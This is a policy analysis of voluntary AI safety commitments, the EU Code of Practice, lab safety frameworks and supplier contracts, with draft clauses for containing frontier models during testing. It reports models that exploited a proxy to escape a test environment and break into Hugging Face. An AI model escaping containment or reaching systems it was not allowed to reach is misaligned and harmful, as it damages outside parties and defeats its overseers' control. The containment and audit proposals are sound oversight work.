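> A company that trains a frontier model must follow this rule whenever it trains or tests the model while the model can run commands or use a network. Before each run, the company must list the computer systems that the model may reach and get their owners' consent. An engineer from outside the test team must try to break out of each test environment before its first use and after every change to it, and must record the result. The company must log every connection, store the logs on a machine that the model cannot alter, and keep them for two years. If the model reaches a system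 that is not on the list, the company must stop the run and tell that system's owner within 24 hours of the connection. It must give the logs to its external auditor within five days. Every three months, the auditor must examine a sample of runs it chooses and publish the number of breaches it finds.

Whether something was "unintended" depends on what somebody at the lab had in mind, which is hard to establish after an accident. The list records that intention before the run starts. It has to name individual systems, because an entry like "the internet" would permit everything.

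The illustrative clause might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. According to Ballard Spahr, the models found a weakness in a proxy, a server that relays network traffic, and used it to reach the open internet on July 9. They broke into Hugging Face two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, describing about 17,000 actions, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible days after that. The clause would have required OpenAI to stop the run by July 10, before the break-in. This would have worked only if OpenAI had logged connections somewhere beyond the proxy, because the proxy itself failed.

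The 24 hours run from the connection, whether or not anyone has noticed it, because starting the clock at discovery would favour the lab with the worst monitoring. This is harsh on a lab that misses a breach in good faith, so an initiative could keep the strict clock but treat an honest late report more leniently than a concealed breach.

The clause leaves out deployment, which the Accord includes. Once customers run a model, they decide which systems it may reach, and the lab can't list those in advance. A separate clause would have to give that duty to the customer and require the lab to provide the controls needed to carry it out.

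A company that runs tests for the lab is in a different position. It builds the test environment but can't retrain the model, and it probably wants the lab's next contract. Its version might read:

> This rule applies whenever a company tests a frontier model for a lab and lets the model run commands or use a network. At least two days before testing starts, the tester must send the lab a map of the test environment and written consent from the owner of every system that the model may reach. The tester must log all traffic into and out of the environment on a machine that the model cannot alter, and keep the logs for two years. If the model reaches any other system, the tester must cut the connection and tell both the lab and that system's owner within 24 hours of the connection. Within five days, the tester must send its logs, and the lab must send its record of what the model wrote, to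 an auditor that does no other work for either company. The auditor must report to the initiative within 30 days.

When the model runs on the lab's computers, the tester can see the network traffic, but the lab holds the record of what the model wrote. Neither can reconstruct the accident alone, so the auditor needs both records. The tester has to tell the system's owner directly because, if it told only its client, the client might decide whether anyone else hears about the accident. If both versions apply, the owner might get two notices about one break-in, but that is a small drawback compared with the lab and the tester each assuming that the other has called.

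No testing company signed the Accord. A clause like this would bind a testing company only if the company joined the initiative or the lab put the terms into their contract.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code comes much closer to a checkable norm. Any developer of a general-purpose model can use its chapters on transparency and copyright, while its safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. Some of its duties are quite exact. For example, under the transparency chapter, a downstream firm that requests documentation about a model should generally get it within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.

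The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by deliberate attack, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and the hardware they run on. The safety chapter turns these duties into procedures. The main measures, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, require a lab to write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date, identify the systemic risks its model could create, and develop scenarios of how they might occur. The lab also sends the AI Office a report on each model. If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

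The Code therefore identifies the firms that must act, the documents they must produce, the deadlines and a public body that reads the results. Two weaknesses remain. First, the reporting deadline runs from when the lab learns that its model was involved, so a lab that is slow to recognise its own model, as OpenAI was in July, would not be late under the Code. Second, each lab sets and justifies its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that justification, but the Code gives it no threshold of its own to apply, so the Code only partly meets Just Security's test on the most important question, which is how much risk is acceptable.

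The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January. Meta did not sign because of what it called legal ambiguities and overly broad obligations, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign EU's AI code of practice*.

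Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both the Code and the Accord, while Meta has signed only the Accord. Meta's choice fits Zuckerberg's opposition to shared standards, since each company writes its own standards under the Accord, while a regulator reads them under the Code. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

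Firms further down the supply chain have less specific guidance. The Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or agencies use to decide on benefits. Providers of these systems are supposed to certify them against harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write to support a law. Those bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, so the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028. Just Security reports that providers are meanwhile working out for themselves what compliance means. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model therefore has no official figure for an acceptable error rate, even though the model's developer may have a dated list of things to do.

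### Precise or flexible rules

The argument for flexible norms is that precise ones soon go out of date. The Cato Institute praises the Accord on these grounds, arguing that rules written before any harm occurs tend to be overly prescriptive, and that labs can adapt their controls and choose specialist auditors without waiting for a government licence. Wijen's warning about strict, uniform rules supports part of this argument.

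American employment law shows that a precise rule is useful but can become outdated. The Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but does not define a disparity. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 set out how to compare pass rates, how large a gap counts as a problem and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. Employers and courts could both apply them. However, the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and nobody has produced an equivalent for hiring tools that use machine learning. This failure to update the guidelines did more damage than their precision. Just Security reports that the companies running those tools now settle these questions themselves.

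Leaving a norm's details for later makes it hard to evaluate. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died in 2025, defined "high-impact" systems and the duties attached to them in general terms, and left the specifics to regulations that a ministry would write afterwards. Companies, unions, academics and civil-society groups all objected that they couldn't assess rules that didn't exist yet.

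Much of the disagreement goes away if a drafter treats the six parts separately, because some go out of date faster than others. A duty to keep connection logs for two years and show them to an auditor will probably suit next year's models as well as this year's. The choice of test, and the score that counts as dangerous, may be out of date in six months. A convener can set the evidence, the deadlines and the reviewer in the main text, and put the tests and thresholds in an annex with an expiry date. The expiry date forces somebody to revisit the annex, a requirement the 1978 guidelines lacked.

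A norm can also let a company depart from a prescribed method if the company proves that its own works equally well. The EU's separate code on labelling AI-made content lets signatories use other marking techniques if they can show the authorities that these are equally robust, reliable, effective and interoperable, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. This keeps the burden of proof on the company, whereas the word "robust" in the Accord leaves a critic to prove that the controls are inadequate.

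Such exceptions need to be guarded against abuse. The Code of Practice has "marginal risk" clauses, which consider how much danger a model adds to what already exists. A lab could use this reasoning to excuse almost any release, since a rival will usually have a model nearly as dangerous. At a meeting on July 17, 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they could rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. It also said that a risk assessment can take into account how people actually use a model, in addition to the tests before release. The Office published its account of the meeting on August 3, which gave signatories a written interpretation in under three weeks. The European standards bodies, which follow a much heavier procedure, were almost a year late by then.

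A regulator chairs those meetings, but the Accord's signatories are rivals who have agreed to set standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies could reduce the legal risk by confining their meetings to technical methods and publishing the minutes, which would also let outsiders see who asked to change a threshold.

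## Checking whether signatories keep their word

An initiative that wants suppliers and customers to follow its norms should first check whether the labs do. A cloud company has little reason to accept a safeguard if the lab asking for it ignores it. Several groups of researchers have compared the labs' conduct with their promises, mostly by reading what the labs publish.

### The 2023 White House commitments

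In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and the data supplier Scale AI, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to deliberately attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models, research the risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

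Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They drew the indicators from the eight commitments and tied each one to a passage of the original text. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

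The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They read model documentation, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents fell short or none turned up. Two team members scored every indicator separately and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

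Two people guessing at random would agree on about half of a set of yes-or-no questions, so 75.6% agreement means the scores still depend a good deal on judgement. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording. One commitment mentions "protecting children" but doesn't specify how. Meta got this point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

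The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute test their models.

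Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The 22.9% matches their score table, which shows 11 of a possible 48 points. But three of those points went to Palantir, a software company that received them by default because Wang and colleagues did not consider it a frontier developer. Without those three points the average is 17%, and the paper's introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero. The correct average of the published scores is therefore 22.9%, but 17% better reflects what the companies had shown they do.

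The paper recommends that a commitment state its goal precisely and specify what evidence would count as meeting it. The public should also be able to verify what companies have done, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists the actions taken on each commitment. The paper cites as a good example a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken. Anthropic decides what goes on that page, but critics can at least see which actions it cites as evidence.

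Wang and colleagues also recommend fitting commitments to a company's place in the supply chain. The White House asked labs, a chip maker, a data supplier and a phone maker for nearly the same commitments, so some companies that barely develop models promised to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues suggest writing commitments for a single layer of the supply chain or, if a company works in several layers, for that company by name. The White House did this in 2024, when it obtained commitments against image-based sexual abuse that gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match the platforms they run. The 2026 White House Accord returned to using one text for all companies, including Nvidia.

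### What such scores can show

A company got a zero in this study if it published no evidence of a practice, even if it followed the practice. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and still got no point for red-teaming, because nothing it published showed that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security, though they may have. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a low score on the other seven doesn't prove that a company broke its word. A company may also have a good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights, since the description would help a thief.

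Some companies received points by default for indicators that did not apply to them. The commitment on marking AI-made content had the highest average score, 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and the scorers gave each of them, including Anthropic, all four points. Palantir got half of its 14 points by default. At least 35 of the 256 points that the scorers awarded were default points. Leaving out the indicators that did not apply would lower the overall average only slightly, to about 50%, but would lower the average of the ten companies outside the Forum from 40.7% to about 34%.

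A convener who repeats the exercise can avoid both problems by scoring each indicator as "met", "not met", "no evidence" or "not applicable" instead of yes or no. Where evidence is missing, the convener can ask the company for it, in confidence if necessary, before recording a failure.

The gap between Forum members and the rest is harder to interpret. Membership may make companies more careful, since the Forum publishes technical guidance intended partly to help with voluntary commitments, or careful companies may be more likely to join. Members are also mostly rich companies with many staff to write documentation, and the commitments were designed for businesses like theirs. On two of the 30 indicators, the scorers gave credit for Forum membership itself, because they counted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies. Dropping those two narrows the gap only from 34 percentage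 points to about 30, so most of it must have another cause.

The date of signing raises the same difficulty. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the first group's two extra months can hardly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, which signed in July but did not belong to the Forum, scored 36.7%. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, though one company is weak evidence.

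To find out whether signing changes conduct, someone would have to score the same companies before and after they sign, and compare them with similar companies that don't sign. The 2024 scores have no baseline from before companies signed. An initiative could create one with little effort by scoring applicants on the day they apply.

### The Seoul commitments

The next large set of promises came from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies joined the agreement at the summit and four more joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will identify and limit severe risks. The company had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also promised "not to develop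 or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

One part of this promise, publishing a framework, is very easy to check. Twelve of the 20 companies had published one by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two are partial cases. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026, two years after they promised one.

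*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the commitments in each of the twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry might be expected to score poorly. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

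The low scores come largely from wording that leaves companies free to decide later. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on terms like "severe" without measurable conditions. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's framework provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

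Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose SaferAI's role and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a sceptical reader can check G42's. They also point out that they graded what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. A company would therefore look worse than it is if it had strong practices but a sparse document, or better if it followed a detailed document poorly.

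They report one plain breach, by xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the document that usually describes a model's tests) although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack skills, and the final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

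### The picture in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators, including test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. OpenAI had received a C+ the previous winter. xAI fell from a D to an F, and DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. None got better than a D+ in this area, and six of the nine got an F.

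These grades reflect expert opinion much more than the 2024 scores did. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a C to a particular broken or kept promise. But experts can consider things that a yes-or-no indicator misses, such as a long safety framework that doesn't specify who has the authority to stop a release.

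The table shows how the ten companies with the most overlap did in the three assessments. The first column gives their scores on the White House commitments, the second the scores Stelling and colleagues gave the companies' frameworks, and the third the grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Safety framework (2025) | Overall grade (July 2026) |
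|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | none published | F |

The companies rank similarly in each column, which is some evidence that the assessments pick up a real difference between them. The percentages can't be compared across columns, because they come from different questions. Anthropic's 80% and 34%, for example, don't reflect a collapse in its safety practices. A company can truthfully advertise whichever percentage makes it look better, so customers should ask what that percentage measures.

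AI developers appear to have become less transparent. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly survey of what they disclose, the average score fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 the year before. Part of this fall may be due to changes in the survey. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time since 2023, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the added companies don't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, since Meta was in both editions.

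The 13 companies fell into three groups, averaging about 75, 35 and 15 points, according to Stanford University (2025). IBM scored highest, but it is also one of the two partial cases among the Seoul signatories and scored zero on weight security in the 2024 study. A company can be very open about how it builds its models and still publish little about preventing a catastrophe.

Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. An initiative needs this information to find out whether a lab's suppliers follow a norm, since it can't check a data supplier it can't identify. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into their models. These four may simply have less to hide, but business customers may also be asking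 for the information before they buy. If so, large customers could press other labs for it too.

All these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. In September 2026, several lab leaders called for outside evaluators to examine their models or work inside their companies. An evaluator working inside a company could have established whether a zero like Salesforce's reflected missing practices or only missing documentation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the proposal but told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She also wanted measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

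### When a company changes its promise

A company breaks a promise if it acts against a rule that is still in force. If it rewrites the rule first, a checker who compares its later conduct only with the current text may find nothing wrong. The best-documented case is Anthropic's.

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and dropped that commitment.

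The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards, which are aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It moves protecting Anthropic's model weights from theft by governments to the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

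Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest level of security was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. An executive gave the competitive reason more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

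Critics say the company gave up its most important promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies had abandoned the principle of releasing a system only with safeguards that matched its abilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The same four companies had earlier banned military uses of their models and then gradually reversed those bans.

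Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reacted badly to the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Keeping the promise and relying on the footnote would have given it a reason to play down how much danger its own model added, so they preferred that it say openly what it would not do. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and note that it still largely sets its own goals and marks its own progress.

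Their defence is persuasive about honesty, but the promise still fails to serve its purpose. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and if the company can withdraw the pledge at that point, outsiders can't rely on it beforehand. The change didn't breach Anthropic's policy, but it is good evidence of how reliable this kind of promise is. Laws that penalise companies for breaking their own published policies could make this worse by giving them a reason to promise less.

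Anthropic can revise its own policy whenever it likes, but it made the Seoul commitments alongside other companies and at the request of governments. The sentence about not developing or deploying a model makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it still complies, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it does.

If several labs each say they would pause if the others did, a shared body can ask them all to sign the same conditional promise. This would be harder to check than a unilateral pledge, because each lab would need reliable information about the others' safeguards. It could also lower standards if labs came to judge acceptable risk by what others do, which Stelling and colleagues fear is already happening in some frameworks.

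The body would also need rules for changing a promise. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists a version 3.4. Anyone judging Anthropic's conduct has to know which version applied at the time. Anthropic keeps its old versions online and publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version for most revisions, but it lists none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. An initiative could require signatories to announce a change 60 days ahead, publish a marked-up comparison and explain each deletion. A lab could still withdraw a promise, but its customers and rivals would have two months to object before the withdrawal took effect.

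## Passing a norm on by contract, licence and control of access

Suppose a lab promises to isolate every model during testing, and then hires another firm to run the tests. The promise binds only the lab. To bind the testing firm, the lab has to put the duty into the contract, make it a condition of getting the work, or set up the tests so that the model cannot reach the internet.

### The instruments

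A supplier code of conduct is a list of minimum standards that a buyer publishes and expects its suppliers to meet. Codes differ in how far down the supply chain they are meant to apply. Google tells its suppliers to make their own suppliers comply "across their supply chains". The chip maker AMD requires its suppliers, at a minimum, to get the next tier to acknowledge and implement its code. A second-tier supplier that implements the code has to pass it on to its own suppliers, so the code could reach further down the chain. But AMD usually has no contract with the second-tier supplier and would struggle to find out whether it passed the code on.

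A flow-down clause turns this expectation into a contract term. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), part of its supply contracts, require a supplier to sign written agreements with its subcontractors that contain safeguards "at least as stringent" as OpenAI's own. If a subcontractor breaches those safeguards, OpenAI's claim is normally against the supplier, which then has to pursue the subcontractor.

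A buyer who sends a supplier a procurement questionnaire about its practices mostly has to take the answers on trust. When certification is required, the buyer also has the word of an outside assessor.

A lab sets a usage policy for its customers, who accept it when they open an account. The policy typically forbids uses such as making weapons, and customers who build applications must impose similar rules on their own users. A lab that releases a model's weights relies on a licence instead. The licence of BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, bans a list of uses in its behavioural-use clauses, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include those bans in their own terms. In practice, people often leave such terms out when they reuse models.

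If a model runs on the lab's computers, the lab can enforce a norm through technical controls, without relying on anyone to repeat a clause in a contract. It can block a request for help with a pathogen, limit how much an account can do, or close the account. These controls work on both direct customers and users five contracts away, because they all send their requests to the same model.

| Instrument | Who bears most of the cost | What the lead firm can see | How far it reaches |
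|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier code | The supplier | Records it asks for and audits it arranges | One step, and further if each supplier passes it on |
| Flow-down clause | Each firm that signs | Its own partner's records, and the rest at second hand | As far as each firm repeats the clause |
| Questionnaire | The supplier, which may answer dozens | The supplier's own answers | One step |
| Required certification | The supplier | A certificate or letter, but often not the problems behind it | Usually one step |
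| Usage policy | The lab for monitoring, the builder for policing its users | Requests that reach the lab's computers | The customer, and its users if the customer passes the rules on |
| Model licence | Whoever reuses the model, and the lab if it sues | Almost nothing after the download | Every copy on paper, but only as far as people keep the terms |
| Control of access | The lab | Accounts and requests, but not what people do with the answers | Everyone who sends a request, until someone else has the weights |

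### What labs ask of their suppliers

The published supplier terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deal far more with workers and data than with dangerous models. OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct, updated on October 15 (OpenAI, 2026), draws on that of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body that began in electronics. The code bans forced labour, generally limits the working week to 60 hours and sets environmental duties for data centres. A long passage protects people who label data or attack models to find flaws. Their employers must tell them about psychologically unsafe work when recruiting them, and let them refuse such tasks without losing pay they are legally owed.

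Some of the Code's duties concern AI safety. A supplier may not conceal "safety-relevant defects" in the data, evaluations or AI tools it provides, and must reduce the foreseeable risks these create. It must get OpenAI's approval before an AI tool handles OpenAI's data, and report a security incident within 48 hours of learning of it. However, the Code does not mention the Preparedness Framework, which sets OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous abilities, and does not require suppliers to isolate a model during testing. OpenAI issued this version three months after its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

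The security measures in OpenAI's contracts fill only part of this gap. Suppliers must block any network traffic they have not permitted, which would make an escape harder. But the measures define a security incident as one that affects OpenAI's data inside the supplier's systems. If a model left a tester's network and attacked a hospital, the tester could argue that no incident had occurred. The Code's wording is broader and includes "compromised models or systems", which might cover the attack. A tester should not have to settle this question during the 48 hours.

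Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), a standard contract for buying services, is stricter about subcontractors. A contractor needs Anthropic's written consent to use them and remains liable for everything they do. The contractor must report a security incident within 48 hours of discovering it, even if it doesn't yet know what happened. Firms that supply crowd workers must meet minimum standards for the workers' wellbeing. The agreement imposes no duty specific to AI safety, but contractors who use Anthropic's networks or equipment must follow any policy Anthropic gives them. Anthropic could probably use this term to impose a rule about isolating models without renegotiating each contract.

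Google's code covers labour, workplace safety, the environment and business ethics, but its chapters on these subjects set no duties about AI models. Any of the three companies may ask for more in individual contracts, but outsiders rarely see those. Anthropic's agreement bars each side from making public statements about the agreement without the other's approval. An initiative that wants to check whether labs pass on its norms would need the labs to grant it an exception to such terms.

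Microsoft, which also trains its own models, asks more of its suppliers on AI. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of an AI system to declare each year that it meets Microsoft's requirements, and to support the declaration with an independent assessment or a certificate under ISO 42001, the procedural standard for managing AI. If a supplier takes more than 90 days to complete its declaration, it gets a "Red" status, and Microsoft's purchasing system stops new orders that fall under the programme. This makes the penalty credible, because no manager has to decide to stop buying from a useful supplier.

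The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. It must correct every failing before it submits the assessor's letter, which must not mention any requirement that the supplier cannot meet. This gets problems fixed, but Microsoft can't tell from the letter what they were, or whether the supplier had its safeguards all along or had to rebuild them in a hurry.

Microsoft (2026) lists 13 requirements for AI systems in its data protection rules for suppliers. A supplier must have a plan for rolling back a failed system, including how long this would take, and must specify acceptable error ranges for each intended use. A supplier that finds the system unfit for one of those uses must tell its customers and either fix the problem or stop using the system. It must also document its defences against known attacks, such as prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

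Microsoft used to expressly require suppliers to red-team their AI systems and deal with the weaknesses before deployment. It dropped this requirement in March 2026, according to *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) by Schellman, a firm that sells assessments under these rules. Suppliers must still describe their defences.

*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that audits, impact assessments and certificates for AI concentrate on harm at or after the point of use, and generally overlook mining, energy use and exploitative data work further upstream. The labs' supplier codes cover many of these upstream harms at length, but contain little about what a supplier's mistake could let a model do.

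### When a lead firm has leverage

A lead firm can usually impose its terms on a partner that would lose more than the lead firm would if they parted. Which side would lose more depends on how much of the partner's revenue is at stake and how easily each could replace the other. The lead firm also has to be able to detect breaches. It can directly threaten only the firms it deals with, so its leverage weakens as the chain of firms gets longer.

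A ten-person company that sells only a legal assistant built on a lab's model might pay the lab $300,000 a year, while the lab's revenue is $30 billion. If the lab closes the account, the lab loses 0.001% of its revenue, but the company may lose all of its own until it has rebuilt the product on another model. The lab can see the requests and deals with the company directly. The company's main defence is to move to a rival lab with looser rules, but it loses this option if the rival has adopted the same norm. A shared norm therefore gives labs much more power over small customers than separate policies do.

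A lab that asks a cloud company for a safeguard is in nearly the opposite position. It may have some influence as a very large customer, but it can't quickly move a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips, few other companies could host it, and when chips are scarce the cloud company can rent the same ones to somebody else. The lab also sees only the parts of the data centre that the cloud company shows it. The cloud company is better placed to check the lab, since it can require information from its customers and cut off their computing. A lab has the most influence before it signs a contract for several years of computing, while two or more providers are still competing for its business. An initiative that wants cloud companies to accept a clause should have the text ready by then.

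A government agency may bring in little of a lab's revenue and still have more bargaining power than the lab, because the state has powers that ordinary customers lack. It can change the law or shut the lab out of public contracts, as Anthropic learned in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Secrecy also prevents a lab from seeing much of what a defence or intelligence agency does with a model.

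A lead firm with strong leverage over a supplier can get it to sign a code without getting honest reports from it. A small testing firm that earns 80% of its revenue from one lab will sign almost any code, but it also has a strong reason to hide an accident from that lab.

### How duties get lost along the chain

A duty can disappear without anyone intending to evade it. A lawyer may reuse an old template, or a subcontractor may start work before signing anything. Suppose a duty has to pass from a lab to a model host, then to an application builder, and then to a hospital. If each handover preserves the duty 80% of the time, it reaches the hospital about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

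If each handover keeps the duty with probability *p*, a chain of *n* handovers keeps it with probability *p*ⁿ. At 80% per handover, a chain of five keeps the duty only 33% of the time. For 90% of chains to keep it through three handovers, each handover would have to keep it about 97% of the time. The 80% is only an illustration, and an initiative should replace it with a rate from a sample of real contracts.

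This calculation assumes that success at one handover doesn't make success at the next any more or less likely, but careful firms may choose careful partners. If half of the chains keep the duty 95% of the time at each handover and the other half 65% of the time, the average is still 80%, but 57% of chains keep it to the end. With an 80% rate at each of three handovers, the share of chains that keep the duty throughout can range from 40%, if the failures always fall in different chains, to 80%, if the same fifth of chains fails at every handover.

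Supply chains also share firms. If a model host that serves 5,000 application builders drops a clause from its standard terms, the clause disappears from all 5,000 chains at once. Sharing a host also makes the problem easier to fix, because correcting one template restores the clause for everyone who signs the new terms.

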